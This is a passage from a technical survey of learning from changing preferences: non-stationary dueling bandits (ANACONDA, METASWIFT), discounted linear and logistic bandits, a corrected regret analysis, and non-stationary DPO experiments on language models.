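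log³T × K√((N+1)T)

provided every round has a Condorcet winner. The losing arms need not form any order. The dependence on N and T is the best possible up to logarithms, but the lower bound contains √K where ANACONDA has K. The extra factor arises because the learner spreads its duels over all K² ordered pairs.

As with META, the constants matter. For three styles and four changes of winner, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until T reaches about 40 billion, even with a leading constant of 1. The elimination rule is also slow because it requires a total lead of C ln T × K√n over n rounds, where C is an unspecified constant. With C = 1 and T = 100,000, a style that loses 65 percent of its duels with a rival would not be eliminated for about 53,000 rounds.

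### Changes of winner that do not matter

N can also be large when the changes matter little. Suppose brief and stepwise swap the lead every 1,000 questions, but the leader wins only 51 percent of their duels, and chatty loses to both 70 percent of the time. Over 100,000 questions, N is 99. A system that always uses brief has a regret of 0.01 on half the questions, or 500 in total.

Suk and Kpotufe defined significant shifts for rewards. The same definition applies to duels, except that the loss of arm a in round t is now Pₜ(wₜ, a) − 1/2, where wₜ is the Condorcet winner of that round. A significant shift occurs once every arm has lost at least about √(Kn) over some stretch of n rounds since the last significant shift. In the example, the threshold for the whole run is about 548. The arm brief loses 500 over the run, and its loss on every shorter interval is also below the threshold for that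 length, so there are 99 changes of winner but no significant shift.

Kleine Buening and Saha proved that if preferences in every round satisfy two conditions, ANACONDA's regret is of order K√((J+1)T) up to logarithmic factors, where J is the number of significant shifts. Let δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − 1/2 be the lead of arm i over arm j, and suppose i beats j and j beats k.

- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): δ(i, k) ≥ max( δ(i, j), δ(j, k) ). The lead of the top arm over the bottom one is at least as large as either of the smaller steps.
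- The stochastic triangle inequality (STI): δ(i, k) ≤ δ(i, j) + δ(j, k). That lead is no larger than the two steps together.

If brief beats stepwise with probability 0.6 and stepwise beats chatty with probability 0.7, SST requires brief to beat chatty with probability at least 0.7, and STI allows at most 0.8. The Bradley–Terry model gives 0.78. The matrix at the start of this section violates SST, because brief leads chatty by 0.05 while stepwise, in its good periods, leads chatty by 0.5.

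SST holds whenever each arm has a score and the chance of winning rises with the difference in scores. Kleine Buening and Saha write that STI also holds under this assumption, but it fails if users barely notice a small difference in score and react strongly to one twice as large. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies STI because its curve is steepest at zero and flattens as the difference grows.

Under the same two conditions, ANACONDA also has a bound for gradual drift, again without advance knowledge. With Ṽ for the winner variation, it is of order

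K√T + Ṽ^(1/3) (KT)^(2/3)

up to logarithms. For three styles, 100,000 questions and Ṽ = 1, this is about 5,400, compared with 3,100 for the lower-bound rate. The bound in N cannot replace it, since two nearly equal arms can swap the lead thousands of times while hardly moving.

### A safe arm that no learner can identify

Kleine Buening and Saha left open whether significant shifts could be tracked without such conditions. Suk and Agarwal (2023) proved in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* that having a Condorcet winner in every round is not enough, and neither is SST or STI alone.

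Their argument uses two preference matrices that mirror each other. With the answer styles and a lead of 0.001, they are:

| Probability | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Brief beats stepwise | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Stepwise beats chatty | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Brief beats chatty | 1 | 0 |

In each round, a fair coin flip decides whether matrix A or matrix B applies. Brief is the winner under A and chatty is the winner under B, but stepwise trails the winner by only 0.001 under both. A system that always uses stepwise has a total regret of 100 over 100,000 questions, so there is no significant shift.

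The learner cannot discover which style is the safe one in the middle. Averaged over the coin flips, each style beats each other style exactly half the time, so the result of every duel is a random bit. The results would look the same if brief or chatty were the safe style. If all three possibilities are equally likely, each style the learner plays has a two-thirds chance of being one of the extremes, which incur regret 1/2 in half of all rounds. The expected regret is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 per round, or about 16,700 in total. Suk and Agarwal's theorem gives a lower bound of T/8 for any algorithm.

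This is consistent with ANACONDA's bound in N, because the winner changes in about half of all rounds. It also shows how comparisons differ from ratings. If users rated each answer, a style within 0.001 of the best in every round would have an average rating within 0.001 of the highest. In duels, the safe style wins half the time against each rival, as every other style does.

The two matrices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST) but violate the stochastic triangle inequality (STI), since brief leads chatty by 0.5 under A while the margins of the two steps between them add up to 0.002. They also fit a model that gives each arm a score, in which users hardly notice a difference of 1 and always notice a difference of 2. Suk and Agarwal's other construction satisfies STI and violates SST. In it, the safest arm is one that loses to both others by a tiny margin in every round, because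 the other two randomly alternate in which one beats the other with certainty.

A mixed population of users can have the same effect as tastes that flip at random with every question. Suppose half the users have matrix A, the other half have matrix B, and they arrive in random order. Stepwise is then a compromise that comes close to every user's favourite, but a learner that cannot tell the two groups apart cannot identify it from comparisons.

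### What the two conditions make possible

When SST and STI both hold, a reliable arm can again serve as a yardstick. For any arms b and c and the current winner w,

δ(w, c) ≤ 2δ(w, b) + δ(b, c)

If b beats c, the inequality follows from STI. If c beats b, it follows from SST, which implies that c trails the winner by no more than b does and leads b by no more than the winner does. So if b is always close to the winner, an arm c can have a large loss only if it also loses clearly to b, which the learner can observe.

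Suk and Agarwal's METASWIFT algorithm uses this to avoid testing all pairs. It keeps one candidate arm in every duel and draws the opponent at random from the arms in play. With ten arms in play, it compares each opponent with the candidate in one round out of ten on average, whereas ANACONDA draws a given ordered pair in one round out of a hundred.

Older methods for fixed preferences also keep a candidate, but they rely on a stable ranking, which small changes could upset in every round. METASWIFT instead adds up an arm's results against the whole sequence of past candidates. It eliminates the arm if the candidates together lead by enough, and makes the arm the new candidate if the arm leads by enough. Replays and restarts work as in ANACONDA. Its regret is of order log³T × √(K(J+1)T), which is optimal up to logarithms. Its drift bound, √(KT) + (KṼ)^(1/3) T^(2/3) up to the same logarithms,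 also has the best dependence on K.

Suk and Agarwal tested both algorithms on ten arms over 50,000 rounds. The best arm beat the second best with probability 2/3 and the third best with probability 0.8, and each change reordered the arms at random. The table shows regret averaged over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
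| Interleaved Filtering, for fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random duels | 18,688 | 18,684 |

METASWIFT had about 37 percent less regret than ANACONDA, both when preferences stayed fixed and when they were completely reshuffled four times. The reshuffles raised METASWIFT's regret by only a tenth, so most of it seems to come from the replays it constantly runs to check for changes. When preferences stayed fixed, a method without replays had less than a twentieth of METASWIFT's regret.

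The preferences in these tests follow a Bradley–Terry model, so they satisfy SST and STI. Suk and Agarwal tuned the constants of each algorithm on similar random problems with 0 to 1,000 changes. A deployed system would need comparable data for this tuning. The tests do not include DEX3.S or a sliding window.

### Tracking a Borda winner

A Borda winner exists in every round, whatever the preferences. Suk and Agarwal's later paper, *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, shows that a learner can track significant changes in the Borda winner without assuming SST, STI or a Condorcet winner. Differences in Borda scores are additive, like differences in mean rewards, so the learner can compare other arms against any arm it has not eliminated.

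In the two-matrix problem, stepwise has a Borda score of about 0.5 in every round and the current winner has about 0.75, so stepwise loses about 0.25 per round and is no longer safe under the Borda criterion. Significant shifts are therefore frequent, and the bound correctly allows for linear regret.

Tracking the Borda winner requires more exploration. In the example from the first section, brief beats both other styles with probability 0.51, and stepwise always beats chatty. Stepwise is the Borda winner only because of its results against chatty. A learner that stopped showing chatty would observe only duels between brief and stepwise, which brief wins more often. To keep its Borda estimates current, the learner has to keep showing chatty even after identifying it as the worst style.

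A learner that reserves a fixed share of its rounds for duels between randomly drawn arms faces a trade-off similar to the one for regular checks of bad arms. The best share is again (K/T)^(1/3), and regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). For three styles and 100,000 questions, that share comes to about 3,100 random duels, compared with a √(KT) of 548.

When preferences change, the rate is K^(1/3) T^(2/3) multiplied by the cube root of one plus the number of significant Borda shifts. With four shifts, this is about 5,300 at this horizon, while the T^(5/6) term in Saha and Gupta's earlier bound is 14,700 before its other factors are included. The new rate matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

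### Back to the Condorcet winner

The "weighted" in the title refers to a generalised Borda score that covers both criteria. The ordinary score gives every opponent the same weight. If all the weight is on the current Condorcet winner, an arm's shortfall in score equals its Condorcet regret. The learner does not know these weights, because they change with the winner.

The algorithm does not need to know the weights if the Condorcet winner beats each opponent by at least as much as any other arm does, since the winner then has the highest score under every weighting. Suk and Agarwal call this condition GIC. It is weaker than SST and allows cycles among the losing arms. The opening example violates it because stepwise sometimes does better against chatty than brief does.

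Under GIC, Suk and Agarwal replace N with a count of approximate winner changes, which leaves out some changes between nearly equal winners. This count cannot leave out as many changes as J does. The first impossibility example satisfies SST and therefore GIC, so any count that yields a valid bound must be of order T in that example.

In the table, each count of changes appears as C.

| Condition in every round | Changes counted by C | Rate without logarithms |
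|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | Every change of winner | K√((C+1)T) |
| SST and STI | Significant shifts | √(K(C+1)T) |
| GIC | Approximate winner changes | K^(2/3) (C+1)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| None | Significant Borda shifts | K^(1/3) (C+1)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

The last row measures regret against the Borda winner and the others against the Condorcet winner. If the first and third rows count the same changes, the third rate is lower only when T is less than K²(C+1). With ten arms and 100,000 rounds, that requires about 1,000 changes. The third rate has an advantage when there are many arms or many changes of winner that hardly matter.

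Suk and Agarwal also obtain a drift bound of order K^(1/2) V^(1/4) T^(3/4) under GIC. It was the first drift bound for Condorcet regret that neither required advance knowledge nor assumed both SST and STI. With three styles, 100,000 questions and V = 1, the bound is about 9,700, three times the lower-bound rate.

### When groups disagree

A group's preferences can violate these conditions even if every user's ranking is transitive. Suppose 51 percent of users rank brief first, stepwise second and chatty last, while 49 percent rank stepwise first, chatty second and brief last. Brief then beats each of the others with probability 0.51 and stepwise always beats chatty, which is the matrix from the first section. This matrix violates both SST and GIC because users are split over brief. ANACONDA's bound in N still applies, but the guarantees for significant shifts do not.

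Three equal groups of users can produce a cycle if one ranks brief above stepwise above chatty, another ranks stepwise above chatty above brief, and the third ranks chatty above brief above stepwise. Two thirds of users then prefer brief to stepwise, two thirds prefer stepwise to chatty, and two thirds prefer chatty to brief. Condorcet regret is undefined because there is no winner to compare with. ANACONDA can eliminate all three styles and restart even though preferences never change, because each style loses clearly to another. The Borda criterion is still defined, but it rates all three styles equally.

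*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, if people's rankings are random, the probability of a cycle among the responses approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. A Condorcet winner can still exist, because the cycle may involve only responses that lose to it. Random rankings are also a pessimistic assumption, because real users often agree that some answers are bad.

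*BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Ties in small polls may account for some of the difference. The polls may be closer to the choice among many answer styles than the elections are, but neither dataset shows how preferences change over time.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two language models' answers, for cyclic patterns that a Bradley–Terry model cannot produce. It cautions that pooling votes across prompts and voters can itself create such patterns, but a learner that sees only pooled votes has to handle these patterns whatever their cause. Replacing the human voters with a language model would not restore transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language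 model preferences* (2026) found that the preferences of every model tested violated SST by more than sampling noise could explain.

*Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) uses the Borda winner because a Condorcet winner may not exist throughout a changing sequence. Another option is the von Neumann winner, a random mix of arms that beats or ties each arm on average. It always exists, and in the three-group cycle it uses each style a third of the time.

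The two criteria can favour different arms. Suppose the arms are three styles, where brief beats stepwise with probability 0.6, stepwise beats chatty with 0.9 and chatty beats brief with 0.7. Stepwise is the Borda winner because its average probability of beating the other two is 0.65. The von Neumann winner plays brief four sevenths of the time, stepwise two sevenths and chatty one seventh, which gives it an even chance against each style. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method for finding a regularised version of such a mix, whose probabilities can differ by context, but it assumes that preferences stay fixed over time. Suk and Agarwal say that tracking a changing von Neumann winner without knowing the amount of change remains an open problem.

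### Later extensions

Several papers since 2023 extend parts of these results, but usually without a moving benchmark. For the Borda criterion, Akash and colleagues designed a method that starts by assuming preferences are fixed and switches permanently to a method for arbitrary preferences if it detects a deviation. This protects the learner if preferences change, but regret is still measured against one fixed arm.

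*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) covers problems where the pair shown to a user affects what happens next, as in a conversation of several turns. Preferences may change arbitrarily between conversations, and the losses are based on Borda scores. The best achievable regret still grows as T^(2/3), where T is now the number of conversations. If each conversation has H turns, the effect of one turn on the next multiplies the rate by H^(1/3), or 2 for eight turns. This happens because a comparison that helps identify the Borda winner may also make the rest of the conversation worse. The benchmark is again a single fixed policy. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) covers moving benchmarks, but for a learner that chooses points in a continuous space.

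Other work uses contexts, such as the text of a question, and adapts to the noise in the comparisons. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, obtained regret of order

d √(Σₜ σₜ²) + d

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and σₜ² is the variance of the result in round t. A duel that one side wins 95 percent of the time has a variance of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an even one. But two equally good answers always make for an even duel, so the advantage shrinks as the learner concentrates on the best answers.

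*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2026) extends this approach to neural networks. Its analysis reduces the required network width from about T^14 to about T^6, which is still 10^18 for 1,000 duels. Both results assume fixed preferences. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstationary Linear Bandits* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) handles both noise and drift, but it uses numerical rewards. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* combines preference feedback with drift, but the drift in its main tests changes the scale of the contexts and makes the feedback noisier without changing the underlying preferences.

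## Discounting old preference data in linear, logistic and language models, 2019 to 2026

A system with three answer styles can estimate the appeal of each style from that style's own ratings, but this doesn't work for a system that chooses among 10,000 candidate answers, because it will show most of them rarely or never. With K = 10,000 answers and T = 100,000 questions, the minimax regret rate √(KT) is about 32,000, even if users' tastes never change.

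Linear bandits avoid this by describing every option with d features, such as an answer's length, its number of steps and its warmth. An answer with feature vector x has mean reward

x · θₜ = x₁θₜ,₁ + x₂θₜ,₂ + … + x_d θₜ,d

where the parameter vector θₜ holds the weight that users give to each feature in round t. All options share this vector, so a rating of one long, warm answer is also evidence about other long or warm answers, including ones the learner has never shown. The set of options can differ from one question to the next. When tastes change, θₜ moves, and V now limits the total distance it travels, Σₜ ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖.

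### Discounted least squares

Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, track θₜ with a regression that discounts old ratings. After t rounds with feature vectors xₛ and ratings rₛ, the estimate is the θ that minimises

Σₛ γ^(t−s) (rₛ − xₛ · θ)² + λ‖θ‖²

which has the solution

θ̂ₜ = Mₜ⁻¹ Σₛ γ^(t−s) rₛ xₛ, with Mₜ = Σₛ γ^(t−s) xₛxₛᵀ + λI

The matrix Mₜ records how much recent evidence the learner has about each combination of features. The constant λ keeps the matrix invertible. Without λ, the evidence about warmth would shrink toward zero once the learner stopped showing warm answers, and the regression would no longer have a stable solution.

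Their algorithm, D-LinUCB, chooses the option with the highest value of

x · θ̂ₜ + (a constant) × √(xᵀ Mₜ⁻¹ M̃ₜ Mₜ⁻¹ x)

where M̃ₜ is the same matrix as Mₜ with γ² in place of γ. The square appears because multiplying a noisy rating by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. (The "constant" in fact grows slowly with the amount of data.) The learner can update both matrices after each rating and then delete the rating. With 50 features it stores about 5,000 numbers at any horizon.

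Russac and colleagues tested D-LinUCB with two features over 6,000 rounds, during which θ jumped three times between distant points. D-LinUCB and the sliding-window algorithm of Cheung and colleagues both followed the jumps with some delay. A third algorithm, which tries to detect changes, detected the first jump in 95 of 100 runs, the second in none and the third in 6. This algorithm did better when the ratings were less noisy.

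Another test used 50 features from 30 days of online advertising data, with simulated clicks. At round 4,000, Russac and colleagues reversed the sign of 60 percent of the weights. Ordinary LinUCB, which gives old data full weight, did better than the discounted version before the reversal and much worse after it.

Computing an uncertainty allowance for every option can be slow when there are very many options. *Randomized Exploration for Non-Stationary Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) instead randomly perturbs the discounted estimate of the weights in each round. The learner then needs only the best option under the perturbed weights, which a standard optimiser can often find without checking every option.

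### An eigenvalue bound that fails

Cheung and colleagues and Russac and colleagues both gave a regret rate of d^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for these linear methods, but both relied on a step later found to be wrong. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains the error, which an earlier version of the paper had repeated.

Suppose θ changed once within the learner's memory. Leaving out noise, the discount and the small pull of λ, the estimate is off by

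M⁻¹A (θ_old − θ_new)

where A is the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over the ratings from before the change. The proofs assumed that multiplying by M⁻¹A never makes a vector longer. The error could then be no larger than the change itself.

The eigenvalues of M⁻¹A lie between 0 and 1. If M⁻¹A were symmetric, this would mean it could not lengthen any vector, but the product of two symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1). Both its eigenvalues are 1, yet it turns the vector (0, 1) into (−10, 1), which is about ten times as long.

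They also prove that no argument can justify the step, by constructing feature vectors for which M⁻¹A stretches some vectors by a factor that grows as the square root of the memory length. For example, with a memory of 3,000 rounds, the learner shows answers with features (0.032, 0.9995) for the first 1,000 rounds and (0.022, 0.9997) for the rest, and the stretch factor is 5.9. With a memory of 30,000 rounds, it is 18.5.

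In this example, both kinds of answer consist almost entirely of the second feature. If users' weight on that feature falls by 0.1 after round 1,000, the older answers have better ratings than the newer ones. The regression fits a single θ, so it attributes the gap in ratings to the only thing that distinguishes the two kinds of answer, a slight difference in the first feature. It overestimates the weight of the first feature by 0.58, although that weight never changed.

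### The repaired rate

The stretching multiplies the effect of drift in the bound by √(dτ), where τ is the memory length. The table shows how this changes the best memory length and the rate, omitting constants and logarithms.

| | Original analysis | Repaired analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of drift | τV | √d τ^(3/2) V |
| Cost of noise | dT/√τ | dT/√τ |
| Best memory length | (dT/V)^(2/3) | d^(1/4) (T/V)^(1/2) |
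| Regret | d^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | d^(7/8) V^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Memory for d = 10, T = 100,000, V = 1 | 10,000 | 562 |
| Regret for the same values | 10,000 | 42,170 |

*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) independently gives the same fix and credits Peng Zhao with finding the gap. According to a later version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and now assume orthogonal actions for their T^(2/3) rate.

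Separate arms meet that condition. Each arm is its own feature, with a vector such as (1, 0, 0), so A and M are diagonal. Their product is also diagonal. Each entry is an arm's number of old ratings divided by the sum of λ and its total number of ratings, so it never exceeds 1. Each arm's estimate is an average of its own past means, so ratings of one arm cannot distort the estimate of another.

Zhao and colleagues were unsure whether the worse rate comes from the algorithms or only from the proof. In their example, the large error, 0.58, is in a feature on which the learner has almost no data. If θ can have length 1, the allowance for an answer made up of that feature alone is at least 0.97, which is larger than the error. The error is therefore less harmful than its size suggests, though harder cases may exist.

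Zhao and colleagues also departed from the repaired formula in their own simulations, using ten times the memory length it gives. For a θ that moved along a half circle over 50,000 rounds, they used a memory of 1,500 rounds instead of 150, while the original formula gives about 1,000. Discounting had the lowest regret under this gradual drift. When θ jumped, restarts did slightly better than windows, and both did better than discounting.

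The linear problem itself does allow the faster rate. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, restart at regular intervals but replace LinUCB with a method that tolerates a slightly wrong model. Within a block, they treat θ as fixed at its initial value. With feature vectors of length at most 1, drift makes that model's predictions wrong by at most v, the distance θ travels during the block. Their base method loses about d√n + √d nv over a block of n rounds. With the best block length, the total is of order

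d√T + d^(5/6) V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

In the example from the table, the second term is about 14,700. The learner needs V to choose the block length, but it doesn't need the amount of drift in each block. It runs several copies of the base method, each built for a different amount of error, and learns which to follow. Hu and colleagues still list T^(3/4) as the rate for methods based on LinUCB, including discounted ones.

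### Logistic models and comparisons

A linear model can predict a probability above 1 or below 0. For yes-or-no feedback, a logistic model avoids this by passing x · θₜ through the curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The same model covers Bradley–Terry comparisons. If an answer's score is x · θₜ, the probability that an answer with features x beats one with features x′ is

σ( (x − x′) · θₜ )

so a comparison provides the same information as a yes-or-no rating of a single item with features x − x′. The estimation methods carry over directly. The regret bounds do not, because a logistic bandit seeks the highest probability of a "yes". In a duel, it would pair the best answer with the worst.

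The logistic curve flattens at both ends. Its slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but 0.0066 at z = 5, where one answer wins 99.3 percent of the time. The win rate there hardly changes if the true lead is a little larger or smaller, so the results give little information about θ. Regret bounds therefore often include a power of 1/c, where c is the smallest slope the model allows. If scores can differ by up to 5, 1/c is about 150. Ben Yahmed (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, proves a bound without this unfavourable dependence and concludes that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards. Most known bounds for drifting θ still have this dependence.

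Logistic regression also has no closed-form solution, so the first forgetting methods store all past ratings and refit the model in every round, giving older ratings lower weights. In *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, Lee and Oh (2026) compare their own method, DOMD-GLB, with three of these: BVD-GLM-UCB, from *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021); SC-D-GLUCB, from a 2021 paper by Russac, Faury and others; and SCB-WeightUCB, from a 2023 paper by Wang, Zhao and Zhou.

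| Method | Rate under drift | Rate under sudden changes | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVD-GLM-UCB, 2021 | c^(−1) d^(9/10) V^(1/5) T^(4/5) | | Grows with t |
| SC-D-GLUCB, 2021 | | c^(−1/3) d^(2/3) S^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Grows with t |
| SCB-WeightUCB, 2023 | c^(−1/2) d^(3/4) V^(1/4) T^(3/4) | | Grows with t |
| DOMD-GLB, 2026 | c^(−1/2) d^(3/4) V^(1/4) T^(3/4) | c^(−1/3) d^(2/3) S^(1/3) T^(2/3) | Constant |

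With 1/c = 150, the leading factor falls from 150 in the first row to 12 for the later methods under drift and 5 under sudden changes. The rates remain poor at moderate horizons. For ten features, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, the best drift rate in the table is about 63,000 even if 1/c is 4, its smallest possible value.

DOMD-GLB matches the earlier rates without keeping old ratings. It stores the current estimate θₜ and a matrix Hₜ that measures how much evidence supports the estimate in each direction. When a rating arrives, the new estimate is the θ that minimises

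(approximate loss on the new rating) + (1/2η) (θ − θₜ)ᵀ Aₜ (θ − θₜ), with Aₜ = γHₜ + (1−γ)λI

where η is a constant. The second term penalises movement away from the current estimate, and the penalty is large in directions with much recent evidence. The matrix Hₜ₊₁ is then Aₜ plus the new rating's own contribution. Discounting here does not reweight old ratings, which the learner no longer has. It reduces the resistance to new ones, so that the estimate moves more easily in directions the learner hasn't tested for a while.

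With 50 features, DOMD-GLB stores about 2,500 numbers at any time. A method that stores all past data would hold 5 million after 100,000 rounds and would have to reprocess them at every update.

### Non-stationary DPO

Developers of language models usually learn from a fixed collection of comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each record contains a question q, the answer a that a person preferred and the answer b that the person rejected. Write π(a|q) for the probability that the model in training gives answer a, and π_ref(a|q) for the same probability under a reference model that stays fixed. DPO treats

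β log( π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q) )

as the reward of answer a, up to an amount that is the same for every answer to the question. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. If h is the reward of a minus the reward of b, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that a wins with probability σ(h), and DPO minimises

Σᵢ −log σ(hᵢ)

over all records. This assumes that the reward of an answer never changes. If people's tastes changed while the developer was collecting data, the old records look like labelling errors.

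Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward r(q, a, t) depend on the time t of the comparison. In this time-varying Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a beats b is

σ( r(q, a, t) − r(q, b, t) )

and the aim is to learn the rewards that apply now. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), minimises

Σᵢ −γ^(age of record i) log σ(hᵢ)

where the age is the number of time steps between a record and the newest ones. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Each record pushes the model towards the preferred answer, more strongly if the model currently ranks the pair wrongly, and discounting scales down the push from old records.

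The guarantee covers a simplified model in which the log-probability of an answer is linear in d features, apart from normalisation. With γ = 1 − √(V/(dT)), where T is the number of time steps, the expected reward of the trained model falls short of the best current one by at most the order of

d V^(1/2) n^(−1/4)

up to logarithms, for n comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the shortfall thus takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. If tastes keep drifting at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to n and the bound doesn't shrink at all. The developer must know V, each time step must contain some minimum number of comparisons, and the reference model's answers must vary in every feature.

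### Simulated drift and what the discount does

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences rotated steadily during the middle third of the period and stayed fixed before and after. NS-DPO ranked over 80 percent of new pairs correctly for every γ tested from 0.5 to 0.97 and clearly outperformed DPO.

The design of the test helps to explain this wide range. A γ of 0.97 gives a memory length of 33 steps, the length of the final stable period. Above 0.97, the results approached those of DPO because the model was learning from outdated comparisons. A γ of 0.5 gives a memory length of two steps, or 40 comparisons. Small values still reached good accuracy but needed more training. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length. It did best at about 33 steps, trained slowly at 10 and lost accuracy when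 it included the period of rotation.

For the language model tests, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets. They measured how often the trained model's implied rewards ranked a pair of answers in the same order as current preferences, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time.

The first dataset comes from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers from different countries. The simulated population's opinions shift gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60 percent of pairs correctly, compared with around 55 percent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to ordinary DPO's prompts made little difference.

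In the second dataset, built from 10,000 UltraFeedback records, the preference labels come from the automatic scorer PairRM before a change point and from another scorer, ArmoRM, afterwards. Son and colleagues varied the share of pairs on which the two scorers disagree from 50 to 100 percent. They set γ to 0.95, which gives a memory length of 20 steps. The table shows the share of total weight on records from before the change if records are spread evenly over time.

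| First step with new preferences | Old records, DPO | Old records, NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

When the scorers disagree on every pair, the preferences with more weight should prevail. These are the old preferences under DPO in the last two rows and the new ones under NS-DPO in all three. Consistent with this, NS-DPO stayed above 50 percent throughout, while DPO failed to learn the new preferences as disagreement grew. The gap between them reached 20 percentage points. The two methods performed about equally well when the scorers disagreed on 70 percent of pairs or fewer.

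The third dataset uses prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, with a shift from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. For example, the preferred reply to a question about how to rob a shop changes from a useful one to a safe one. NS-DPO again did better, especially when the change was recent. But here Son and colleagues calculated γ from the true change point t*, as

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − t*)

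This reduces the weight of records from before the change to 1 percent or less. A developer who knew the date of the change could simply delete the older records. With a gradual shift, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points, though its accuracy depended on γ. (The published formula for the gradual shift moves from the new reward back to the old one in the middle period, which is presumably a misprint.)

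When preferences did not change, NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 matched DPO on UltraFeedback, even though its discounted loss is about as noisy as an ordinary loss that uses only the latest 39 of the 100 time steps. Apparently 3,900 comparisons were nearly as good as 10,000 for this task. Discounting could hurt more with only a few hundred comparisons in total.

### A fixed dataset and a learner that asks

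Forgetting old data hurt the learner much more in the 2006 PASCAL challenge when the visitor's tastes never changed, because the learner had to keep retesting bad items. Training on a fixed dataset requires no such tests, so forgetting only makes the estimates noisier.

A fixed dataset also makes it easier to choose the memory length. Bandit-over-bandit has to test one window at a time, whereas a developer can train with several values of γ on the same records and compare the results on held-out recent comparisons. This doesn't require knowing V, but it keeps some of the most valuable data out of training and measures only how well each γ would have suited the recent past.

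The disadvantage is that the developer cannot ask about anything missing from the data. If users have come to like brief answers, but the last 20 time steps contain only comparisons between stepwise and chatty ones, no choice of γ will reveal the change. A bandit algorithm would eventually try brief answers again because its allowance for uncertainty about them grows. NS-DPO instead assumes that the data already covers the relevant answers. Its guarantee also applies only to the end of data collection, while dynamic regret adds up the losses of every round. The trained model does not adapt if preferences change after release. Son and colleagues suggest extending the method to data that arrives over time as future work.

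### Drifting contexts and real dates

The drift in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* affects only the noise, not the preferences. The main example for its algorithm, Dri-MED, is a group of farmers testing treatments over several seasons. Each treatment has several outcomes, such as yield, stability and water use, and each farmer has their own fixed weights for them. A treatment's average outcomes also stay the same, but the results are noisier in some seasons than in others.

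Dri-MED gives noisy results less weight, and its regret grows only as log²T. This doesn't conflict with Garivier and Moulines's lower bound of √T, because each farmer's best treatment stays the same. Dri-MED's regret bound grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest. The method also aims to keep each farmer's expected reward close to or above that of a standard treatment, and the expected number of violations grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The analysis would no longer apply if farmers began to care more about water and less about yield.

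Neither Dri-MED nor NS-DPO has been tested on dated comparisons of answers collected from the same population over months or years. Dri-MED's experiments use synthetic data. The opinions in GlobalOpinionQA come from real people, but the experiment simulates change over time by switching from American to German views. The loan applications that Cheung and colleagues used have real dates, but they record how customers responded to prices, not which of two options they preferred. A simulated change has a known form and date, so the experimenter can check whether γ suits it. With real records, results may shift because tastes change, different people answer or the questions differ, and a discount factor does not distinguish between these causes.

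## What the guarantees assume when human values are what changes

The theorems measure time in rounds, but people's values change over days and years, however many answers they rate. Suppose a system receives n ratings a day and mean rewards drift by v a day. The drift per round is then v/n, and the tuned window of K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) rounds becomes K^(1/3) (n/v)^(2/3) rounds. Dividing by n gives its length in days:

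K^(1/3) n^(−1/3) v^(−2/3)

The table applies this to two answer styles and a drift of 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, a day.

| Ratings a day | Window in ratings | Window in days | Drift within the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 126 | 0.126 |
| 1,000 | 12,600 | 12.6 | 0.0126 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,260,000 | 1.26 | 0.00126 |

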